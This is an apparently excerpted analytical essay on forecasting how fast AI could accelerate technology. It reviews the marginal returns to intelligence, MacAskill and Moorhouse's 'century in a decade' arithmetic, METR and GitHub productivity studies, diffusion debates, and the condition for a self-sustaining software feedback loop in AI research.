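These models need a value of σ for a whole economy. Amodei suggests asking a more specific question about each task: how much does being smarter help, and over what period? He calls the answer the *marginal returns to intelligence*, by analogy with the economist's marginal returns to labour or capital. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots, and a science that has run out of data may gain little from more thought. He lists five factors that could limit progress once intelligence is plentiful:

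- **The speed of the outside world.** This covers the waiting in biology experiments, and also work with hardware, materials and other people.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Superintelligence might not help much, except by speeding up the construction of a larger accelerator.
- **Complexity.** Chaotic systems, such as three bodies orbiting one another, are unpredictable beyond a certain point, and even a very powerful AI could see only slightly further ahead.
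- **Human constraints.** Laws, clinical-trial rules and people's habits slow down the use of new technology. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, and chips can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before they become unreliable.

Amodei expects these factors to limit AI heavily at first and less over time, though physical laws will always remain a limit. For example, an AI system might develop a test in cultured cells that replaces an animal study, design a better instrument or help improve the clinical-trial system. In the table's terms, σ would start low and rise. A forecaster would need to know how fast it rises, which Amodei calls the key question.

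His evidence for high returns in biology is that a few people made many of its major discoveries, often later than they could have, and that many of these discoveries began as small projects that had attracted little interest. This is reasonable evidence that talent was scarce, but weaker evidence about what a million times as much talent would achieve, because equipment and data could then be the scarce inputs. Some discoveries that look overdue may also have depended on tools that weren't available earlier. Cheap genome sequencing, for example, made many later studies possible.

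Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, expects the returns to intelligence to fall. In his Korea Times article *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, he argues that people first apply intelligence where feedback is fast and clear, as in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting. In his view, intelligence is worth less on the problems that remain, such as curing cancer, because living systems can take years to respond to a treatment. If he is right, early successes would be a poor basis for predicting later ones. Mukunda and Amodei could both be right about different periods. Returns might fall as the easy problems run out, then recover when someone invents a faster way to test solutions to the hard ones.

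### The calculation behind a century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the most explicit calculation from AI trends to the speed of technology. It starts at the point where AI research effort equals that of all human researchers, and has five steps:

1. **Growth in AI effort.** The compute needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the compute available to run models grows 2.5-fold. Together these allow 25 times as many AI researchers each year. In the conservative case, algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year and compute only doubles, so effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.
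2. **The target.** At the usual 1.25% a year, a century of progress makes technology about 3.5 times as advanced. To get there in ten years, progress has to be about ten times as fast.
3. **Duplicated work.** With λ at 0.75, progress ten times as fast needs 21.5 times the research effort (10^(1/0.75)).
4. **Harder ideas.** Technology now advances ten times as fast, so ideas also get harder ten times as fast. Research effort must grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade.
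5. **The comparison.** The total requirement is about 620-fold (21.5 × 29). Because effort would in practice build up gradually instead of jumping at the start, they round this up to roughly 1,000-fold. That is a doubling every year, and even the conservative case provides ten thousand times as much.

On these assumptions, they calculate that the conservative case would produce more than 300 years of progress in the decade.

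The tenfold fall in the first step may be too optimistic. MacAskill and Moorhouse infer it partly from training efficiency, but one of their footnotes implies that a tenfold gain in training efficiency cuts running costs only about 3.2-fold. AI effort would then grow about 8-fold a year instead of 25-fold. They also have direct evidence from prices, which fell about 500-fold in under three years for a given score on a broad test of knowledge. Growth in the conservative case is slower than either figure, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which is right.

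The value of λ might even be too low for AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite research that attributes about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers to a fall in average ability as the profession grew. That wouldn't happen to identical copies of an AI system, so a larger share of their added effort would turn into progress.

### Experiments and equipment

A more serious objection is that these five steps treat thinking as the only input to research. Mukunda's counterexample is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that Los Alamos, where the physicists worked, accounted for 4% of the project's cost of almost $2 billion, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb had needed scientists but that scientists alone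 could not have built it.

Costs are an imperfect guide here because some of the 80% paid scientists and engineers to design the plants, and shares of cost don't measure shares of time. Much of the money also went into producing the material for the bombs rather than learning how to make it. The example is therefore stronger evidence about how fast a society can put a technology to use than about how fast researchers can develop one.

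MacAskill and Moorhouse respond by adding physical inputs to the formula:

research effort = C^0.7 × P^0.3

C is cognitive labour, and P is physical labour and equipment. The exponent of 0.7 comes from the share of American research spending that goes on labour. If P stays fixed, a tenfold increase in the pace requires 80 times as much cognitive labour instead of 21.5 times. The paper raises the required growth in cognitive labour over the whole decade from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Its text gives ten-billion-fold growth for the conservative case, but its table gives ten-million-fold. Even the smaller figure is 1,000 times the raised requirement.

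That margin depends on the form of the equation. Multiplying powers of C and P assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. If σ is 0.5, laboratories and equipment would have to grow about 190-fold over the decade for effort to rise 620-fold, even with unlimited thinking. If σ is 0.8, they would have to grow about fivefold. So the value of σ affects the result more than whether AI effort grows fivefold or 25-fold a year.

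MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a formula in which the pace of progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. It represents research in which a growing share of the remaining work has to wait for experiments that cannot run at the same time. With this formula, ten million times the effort makes progress about 13 times as fast, and they concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear". Average progress would be somewhat slower than that, because effort reaches that level only at the end of the decade. If effort grows fivefold a year, the average pace is about seven times normal, which gives about 70 years of progress. The formula also ignores the tendency for ideas to get harder to find.

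They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, for three reasons. The overall pace is an average across fields, so a huge acceleration in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for slow progress in medicine. Abundant AI labour could also make each experiment much more informative by devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to its design and analysis. And AI systems could be better suited to research than human brains, for example because they could master and combine many sciences.

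How well the averaging argument works depends on what the forecast is for. A century of progress in mathematics can't replace a drug trial that nobody has run. A field whose products become very cheap can also shrink as a share of the economy and so count for less in the average, as MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge. Their argument about experiments is stronger, as the 80% project showed, but its strength depends on how much a typical experiment could be improved, which nobody has measured across the sciences. They also expect people, and later robots, to run many more experiments, which would make the speed of research depend on how fast the physical economy can expand.

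### Estimating one technology at a time

In July 2026, Denain and Ho of Epoch AI proposed a way to avoid some of these economy-wide assumptions. An analyst would pick a specific technology, such as a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and sends them onward. The analyst would then state what the AI workforce can do, perhaps by specifying the number of AI workers, their speed, the compute each requires and the machines they control. The last step would be to estimate how long that workforce would need to develop the technology or what resources it would use.

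In an invented example, developing a battery takes three years of design and analysis plus five consecutive eight-month rounds of testing, or 6.3 years in total. An AI workforce that thinks 100 times faster but needs the same tests would take 3.4 years. If better designs reduced the testing to two rounds, it would take 1.4 years, and if simulation replaced all but the last round, about eight months. Battery engineers could form an opinion about how many rounds are necessary, but hardly anyone can judge σ for the whole of science.

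This approach also avoids measuring technology by GDP. GDP values goods and services at what people pay for them, so it can miss much of the change when something becomes cheap. Farming, for example, has become far more productive but now makes up less than 1% of American GDP. Denain and Ho cite a more extreme possibility, in which AI automates everything and growth explodes in every ordinary sense, but measured real GDP growth falls. A medical advance could likewise add years of healthy life with little effect on GDP.

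Denain and Ho know of only one public example of such an analysis, Damon Binder's study of how fast robots could expand energy production. To address the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, they suggest that analysts start with AI systems that only match top human experts. If a billion of those could develop a technology within a few years, smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, analysts would learn which further abilities the forecast depends on.

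Engineers have sometimes foreseen technologies long before anyone could build them. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Denain and Ho acknowledge choosing such examples because they were successes. Tsiolkovsky also showed only that space travel was possible, and nobody could have used his equation to predict that it would take four decades.

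Estimating how long research will take to produce a technology requires knowing how often plans fail when tested. In the same year that the Wright brothers first flew, Samuel Langley made the best-funded attempt at powered flight, with an engine four times as powerful as theirs. According to The Korea Times, his aircraft fell into the Potomac because the design he had tested on small models didn't work at full size. The Wrights succeeded after testing as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. An analyst comparing budgets and engines would probably have picked Langley. A forecast for an AI workforce could be wrong for the same reason if it included the number of researchers and their speed but not the failed tests they would have to learn from.

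## What AI has added to output so far

Forecasts of AI-driven research mostly extrapolate from human researchers, because there is little record yet of what AI adds. Software is the main exception because AI is more capable there than in most kinds of work, developers adopted it early, and their tools record each step from a line of code to a finished product. Researchers can therefore compare the rise in capability with the rise in output and look for what explains any difference.

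### Timing developers with and without AI

The best-known measurement, METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), is now mostly of historical interest. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for years. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, usually a code editor running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster.

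*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reproduces the 19% figure from METR's data but shows that it is uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, while an interval designed for such a small group of developers just includes zero. In the same data, AI increased the developers' total hours by 24%. The two figures differ because the first averages proportional changes, so a ten-minute fix counts as much as a ten-hour one. If AI cuts a one-hour task to half an hour but stretches a ten-hour task to 14 hours, the average task takes 16% less time, but the developer works 32% more hours. Total hours are the better guide to how much a team can produce.

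In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten who had also been in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did join held back tasks for the same reason. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than the trial found.

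Trials that compare people working with and without AI get harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it. As a result, the most rigorous evidence comes from trials of the weakest tools.

### Time saved and value added

Surveys give much larger numbers. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, how AI affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median answers to three questions about the *value* of the work were only 1.4 to 2 times.

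One reason for the difference is that people change what they do when some tasks take less time. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing code changes. Without AI, each document or code change takes an hour. If AI halves the time for a code change, the engineer's old workload of four documents and four code changes takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. If the engineer keeps dividing the day equally, they now produce four documents and eight code changes, which would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. Under simple assumptions, the gain in value is between 33% and 50%.

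The range widens as the speedup grows. If AI cuts a code change from five hours to one, the two figures become 67% and 200%, and METR's illustrative formula gives a 124% gain in value. People who say they work three times as fast are probably thinking of their new tasks, some of which they would not have done before.

METR has several reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. The smallest gains were reported by its own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged their speed in 2025. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase. It also gives little weight to informal polls at Anthropic, reported by Infobae, in which staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

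Records of actual use avoid only some of these problems. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff working with a coding agent and estimate how long each task would have taken without the agent. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. METR treats these estimates as a soft upper limit on the true gain, since people use an agent where it helps most.

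The survey allows a rough estimate of how much value increases with capability. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. Over about the same period, METR's time horizon for leading models rose from one hour to twelve. If these figures are right, each doubling of the horizon raised the value of the work by about 13%. At that rate, the multiplier would reach 2.5 in March 2027 if the horizon doubles every 196 days, and 3.3 if it doubles every 89 days. Respondents expected it to reach 2.5 by then.

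Besides relying on self-reports, the 13% estimate includes gains that would have come without better models, because people also used AI more over that year and learned to use it better. Those gains will run out once everyone who can benefit uses AI all day.

### From written code to used software

Developers save their work in small sets of changes called *commits*. They then submit a *pull request*, which asks colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the main code. When enough has changed, they publish a *release*, the version that users install. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured each stage for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. It compared developers who adopted AI with similar developers in the same week a year earlier.

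The next table shows their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Amount after adopting AI, relative to without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
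| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink further once the software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large marketplaces, with a sharp rise in Apple's App Store and little change on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four, and a growing share of apps had hardly any users. The data can't show whether this is because many of the additional apps are poor or because people need longer to discover them.

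Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to weak links, because people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human work at the next stage, even lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume between tasks in the whole economy.

But the gap between code and releases may have causes other than a bottleneck. AI may write more lines to do the same job, and developers may use it for small improvements they would not have spent time on before. Releases would then lag behind code even if no one was waiting for a reviewer. The estimate of 0.25 is based on the assumption that the whole gap comes from a shortage of human effort, so it may understate how easily AI and human work can substitute for each other.

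Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found more direct evidence of a bottleneck in records from more than 700 software companies up to March 2026. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that after companies introduced coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, with no statistically significant change in the number of planned tasks or product features completed. Work piled up at the review stage, with pull requests taking 49% longer to merge on average and reviewers asking for changes nearly twice as often.

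A company can relieve that bottleneck by handing review to AI as well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that did so. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company didn't limit spending on AI tools. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The typical pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

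He and colleagues attribute only part of this doubling to AI. Their main estimate, based on comparing each developer with their own earlier record and with co-workers in the same months, is a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adopting AI at 14% and 18%, but neither result is statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think these methods underestimate a benefit that grows with use. They also regard the company as close to an ideal case, so the gain elsewhere is likely to be smaller.

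Pull requests across the company tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and AI systems reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Developers did not undo changes more often than before, which is mildly reassuring about quality, although that measure misses defects no one has noticed yet. The study didn't measure releases, customers or revenue, so it shows that a company can get past the review bottleneck but not how much more its customers received.

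Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects that the company had started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance. Much of the world's important software is old, so a forecast based on new projects would probably be too high.

These studies give some evidence that the conversion rate is stable, even though it is low. Demirer and colleagues estimate that autocomplete raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%. A forecaster extrapolating from those two numbers alone would have predicted that a 17.3-fold increase in code would raise releases by 26%, close to the actual 30%. However, the later tools also took over work beyond writing code. The weak-link model implies that without further automation of review and release, each additional line of code would add less than the last.

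He and colleagues tried to find out whether better models or more practice had produced the gains, but they couldn't separate the two because staff used AI more heavily in the same months that new models came out. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it seemed to raise output as much as the real ones. Even a detailed record of software output therefore doesn't give forecasters the number they most want, which is the gain from more capable models when use is held constant.

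### From a result to a usable technology

Impressive demonstrations are even harder to turn into a forecast. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, point out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google didn't say clearly what counted as human help. Google also didn't check whether the agents had copied existing code, although simple operating systems are common student projects and many examples are public. It released neither the code nor the logs, so nobody outside the company could verify the result. Rabanser and colleagues still see the demonstration as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

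In science, the time needed to check a result depends on the field. A mathematical proof is ready to use once someone has verified it, but a medical tool also has to work on patients its developers have never seen. The health-software company Epic had a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

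Testing a new drug in patients can take longer than discovering it. If testing takes eight years, a compound that AI finds in 2026 would reach the market in 2034, however short the search was. The number of new medicines on sale today is therefore a very poor measure of how good AI has become at finding them.

AI could increase the number of new drugs without shortening trials by choosing better compounds to test. If one in ten compounds now passes its trials and better selection made that two in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs. A forecaster would need to know the success rate of AI-selected compounds, which takes years to measure.

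### Firms and the economy

*The Measurement Problem That Enterprises Are Finally Confronting*, published by AlgeriaTech, cites a survey by the consulting firm PwC of 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries. Only 12% said that AI had both raised revenue and cut costs, and 56% said they were getting nothing out of it. Executives may not know what their staff do with AI, and the 12% leaves out companies that gained in only one of the two ways. Still, the chief executives reported much less benefit than METR's respondents, who reported doubled value.

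Part of the explanation is that most people use AI for a small share of their work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. One study estimated that this use raised labour productivity by between 0.125% and 0.875%, equivalent to a 25% gain during the hours when people used it. These figures are two years old, and use has grown since.

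An estimate based on more recent use is far higher. In 2025 Tamkin and McCrory found that people regularly used Claude for tasks making up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that Claude cut the time those tasks took by 80%. Together these imply a productivity gain of about 17% (0.11 × ln 5). METR thinks this is probably too high, because it applies the time saved on particular requests to a whole category of work. A translator who finishes one paragraph five times as fast may not do all translation work five times as fast. If the saving applied to only a fifth of the work in each category, the gain would be 3.5%.

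Studies that count code across a whole population of developers also find smaller gains than studies of keen users. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) examines more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers and estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions (small, reusable blocks of code) in the United States. It also estimates that AI has raised developers' quarterly contributions by 3.6%. Much of the AI-written code seems to have replaced code that people would otherwise have written.

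An effect of this size would be hard to see in national statistics. If AI raised output per hour by 1% over two years, it would add half a percentage point to annual productivity growth, which often varies by more than that for other reasons. Statistical agencies also publish their figures after a delay and later revise them, and they struggle to value software that becomes better or free. Earlier computers had similarly little visible effect on the productivity figures, as the economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson found that American economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked easy to automate. This is good evidence against a large effect by early 2026, but not against a small one or one that is still growing.

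### How fast AI will spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, will keep AI's economic effects slow however quickly the models improve. According to Kapoor's May 2026 summary, companies first have to build products around a new capability, reorganize their work and satisfy regulators. The essay looks at about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly because people find it hard to anticipate how a more complex model will fail.

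The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the boldest users will determine the pace of change, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones. Few hospitals have a good AI system for predicting sepsis, but in one survey 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, without waiting for their hospital to buy anything. In another survey, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

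These surveys show that individuals can take up AI unusually quickly, but not how often they use it or what they produce with it. In Chen and Stratton's sample, 95% of the software companies had introduced coding agents, but the number of tasks the companies completed hadn't clearly changed. He et al. compare AI with the computers that businesses bought between the 1970s and 1990s, which raised productivity only where companies also reorganized their work and trained their staff.

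The two sides also disagree about how quickly AI can learn from the world. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop, with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers could not let cars practise as freely, because mistakes on the road can kill people. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so an AI system that learned as efficiently from experience would not need decades.

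That answer covers learning to drive but not proving that the car is safe. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company's cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that they do no worse. That distance doesn't depend on how quickly the system learned. A company could cover it sooner with more cars, or regulators could accept less direct evidence such as simulations, but either way the pace depends on more than the AI.

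The AI Futures Project's case is stronger for AI companies, which face little regulation and know how to use their own products. It expects the most important early effects in these companies, government and the armed forces, and accepts that factories present more obstacles. Slow adoption outside AI companies would therefore do little to delay better models, but it could hold back the physical economy for years.

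In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines the *diffusion gap* as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being common in them, and AI has so far spread faster. AI could shorten the gap further by installing itself and training staff, while regulation could lengthen it.

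Alexander calls these opinions, and nobody can test them until such an AI exists. He also gives even odds that AI will surpass the greatest human experts in most fields within four years of being able to do ordinary knowledge work. If so, the best AI would probably be far ahead of what most workplaces were using. Even if we knew exactly when AI would be able to do most office jobs, it could still take anywhere from under three years to more than ten before it did half of them.

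## The software feedback loop and when it sustains itself

AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it, without waiting for customers to reorganize. This bears on the argument's fifth premise, that feedback from technology to AI is weak or that forecasters know its strength. The fastest feedback runs through software alone:

1. A more capable model helps with AI research by writing code, running experiments and analysing results.
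2. The company's total research effort rises, even with the same staff.
3. The extra effort turns up better algorithms.
4. The company uses them to train a still more capable model on the same chips, and that model goes back to the first step.

The software feedback loop doesn't require a new factory or power plant, so one cycle might take only months. But better algorithms get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Whether progress keeps speeding up depends on which effect is larger.

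### Deriving the condition

Cunningham and colleagues define *self-sustaining acceleration* as progress in AI capability that keeps speeding up with no growth in staff, chips or other inputs from outside the loop. They use "intelligence explosion" only for capability that becomes infinite in finite time. In their models, even full automation of AI research doesn't guarantee the explosion that Good expected.

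To find the condition, suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1% and ask how much faster new improvements then arrive. There is a direct effect, *s*, because what researchers have already found makes the next improvement easier or harder to find. There is also an effect through AI, which is the product of three elasticities:

- *c*, the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency
- *u*, the response of research effort to capability
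- *p*, the response of the pace of improvement to research effort

The total feedback strength is therefore s + p × u × c. The growth rate of efficiency is the pace of improvement divided by the level already reached. It rises only if a 1% higher level brings a more than 1% higher pace, so the total has to exceed 1. If s alone is below 1, subtracting it from both sides and dividing by 1 − s gives

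p/(1 − s) × u × c > 1

Cunningham and colleagues call p/(1 − s) the *return to research*. When algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady rate, the return to research equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort, so it can be estimated without measuring p and s separately. It corresponds to λ/β in the idea production function. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's values, λ/β is about 0.31 for the whole economy.

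The next table shows what different feedback strengths would do if outside inputs stayed fixed and the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency took six months.

| Total feedback strength | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.0 years | 15 years |
| 1 | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 1.3 | 1.7 years | 2.3 years |

At 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before, so even with AI's help, growth fades unless the company keeps adding people or chips. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. At 1.3, each doubling takes 19% less time than the last, and the equation reaches infinity after 32 months, though the elasticities would probably change before then.

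### A first calibration

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the three factors in the condition. For the return to research, they assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. They assume that research effort also triples, since staff numbers and experimental compute have each grown at about that rate. The return is then ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

They measure capability in ECI points. Across models, each doubling of training compute goes with a gain of about 4.5 points, which makes c about 6.5 when growth is measured in natural logarithms. They assume that better algorithms raise capability as much as the equivalent increase in compute. The ECI's arbitrary unit cancels when u is multiplied by c.

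The condition becomes 1 × u × 6.5 > 1, so each ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. At that value the loop just sustains itself, because doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points, which doubles research effort and leads to another doubling of efficiency. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to sustain the loop.

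To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16). The three factors then multiply to 0.56, so the condition fails. The fourfold figure comes from the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, however, so the productivity gain and the 16-point increase are for different models.

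### How easily the answer changes

Cunningham and colleagues think 9% is probably too high. They consider the fourfold uplift very likely an overestimate, and it applies to people's work, which is only part of research. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's weight in research effort is also a third, making staff four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold. That is about 3% per point, which lowers the product to 0.19.

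But 9% is an average over 16 points, and the gain per point has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The condition depends on the gain from the latest points, which could therefore be much larger than the gain from the first few.

The 15% threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of training is included, but they don't test the condition with it. If research effort still only triples, the return to research rises to 2.1 (ln 10 / ln 3) and the threshold falls to about 7%. The same 9% then meets the condition, with a product of 1.2.

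However, it is hard to change that number without changing the others. If algorithms and compute contribute equally, as the calibration assumes, a tenfold gain in algorithms and a 4.1-fold gain in compute should together add about 24 ECI points a year. The index rose by only about 13 points a year in Ho and colleagues' data. Matching that rise with tenfold algorithmic growth requires c to be 3.5 instead of 6.5, which returns the threshold to about 14%, so 9% again falls below it.

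Progress may since have sped up enough to fit the tenfold figure, at least at Anthropic, where METR found a roughly twofold speedup. But if AI caused much of that speedup, research effort was growing faster than threefold, and the return to research would be lower than 2.1.

A change in research effort alone can also raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Suppose running coding models accounted for 5% of research spending, and this use grew at that rate for a year while everything else tripled. Research effort would then grow about 4.5-fold. If algorithmic efficiency still only tripled, the threshold would rise to 21%. No company could keep up such growth for long. The formula for the return to research assumes steady growth, so it is least reliable when AI use is changing quickly.

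### Partly and fully automated research

Naam was much more sceptical in September 2026, arguing that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A product of 0.56 is too low by a factor of only 1.8. Most of the difference comes from labour's one-third weight, which reduces the product to 0.19, about five times too low. If the true uplift for staff is twofold instead of fourfold, the product is more than ten times too low.

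Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate u, which doesn't rely on asking staff how productive they are. They treat AI's contribution to research as the number of AI researchers multiplied by an adjustment for quality. Older estimates of the trade-off between training a better model and running more copies imply that one ECI point is worth about as much as 16% to 35% more copies. The response of research effort to capability is then

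u = γ × share of research spending that goes on running AI

Here γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. The spending share appears because, if a company divides its money well, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output would rise with 1% more of that input. The companies don't publish this share, so the next table uses three possible values, keeping the return to research at 1 and c at 6.5.

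| Share of research spending on running AI | Product of the three factors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 to 2.0 |

The loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself when AI does 10% of the research, which is the same gap that Naam gives, but it is at or above the threshold when AI does all of it. A forecaster can therefore accept Naam's account of the loop today and still expect acceleration once AI does nearly all the research.

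In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider that later stage and argue from past software progress that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. When AI systems supply all the research labour, doubling software efficiency allows twice as many AI researchers to run on the same chips. Research effort then rises in proportion to software efficiency, u × c is at least 1, and the outcome depends only on the return to research. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* judges that such a loop is more likely to accelerate than not.

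The argument about copies must distinguish training efficiency from running efficiency. If a tenfold gain in training efficiency cuts running costs only 3.2-fold, as one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's footnotes implies, the number of copies grows much less than training efficiency does. Each copy would have to be a better researcher to make up the difference. If the return to research is about 1, as in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, even full automation would leave the loop close to the line between sustaining itself and fading out, where a small error in any factor changes the result.

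Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a more sceptical view with their own economic model, which Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises. They find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an intelligence explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out. In the condition for a self-sustaining loop, the return to research already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so the outcome depends on how quickly that happens.

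### Whether experiments limit the loop

The 100% row in the table is also unrealistic if AI researchers need chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If thinking can't substitute for experiments, a large number of AI researchers would soon be waiting for chips, and each further gain in capability would add less to research effort.

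Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this substitution in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using data on staff, compute and their prices at four leading AI companies. They looked at how the companies split their spending between the two as the price of compute changed relative to wages. If an input's share of spending rises when it gets relatively cheaper, the company is using it in place of the other input, and the elasticity of substitution is above 1. If its share falls instead, the company can't easily replace one input with the other, and the elasticity is below 1.

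When Whitfill and Wu counted all research compute equally, they found that compute and labour were substitutes. But they found that the two were complements, each limiting the value of the other, when they measured compute by how many experiments it could support on models close in size to the leading ones.

The disagreement comes largely from what counts as a unit of experimentation. If the price of compute falls by 30% in a year while the size of a leading model's training run grows fourfold, a full-size experiment becomes 2.8 times as expensive. If a company also spends a larger share of its budget on compute that year, its spending looks like substitution when measured in raw compute, which got cheaper, and like dependence when measured in full-size experiments, which got more expensive.

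Which version is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. The loop can keep going if a change that helps a small model usually helps a large one, because AI researchers can then test many ideas with little compute, but not if many changes have to be tried at full size. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether the need for experimental compute grows as training runs get larger.

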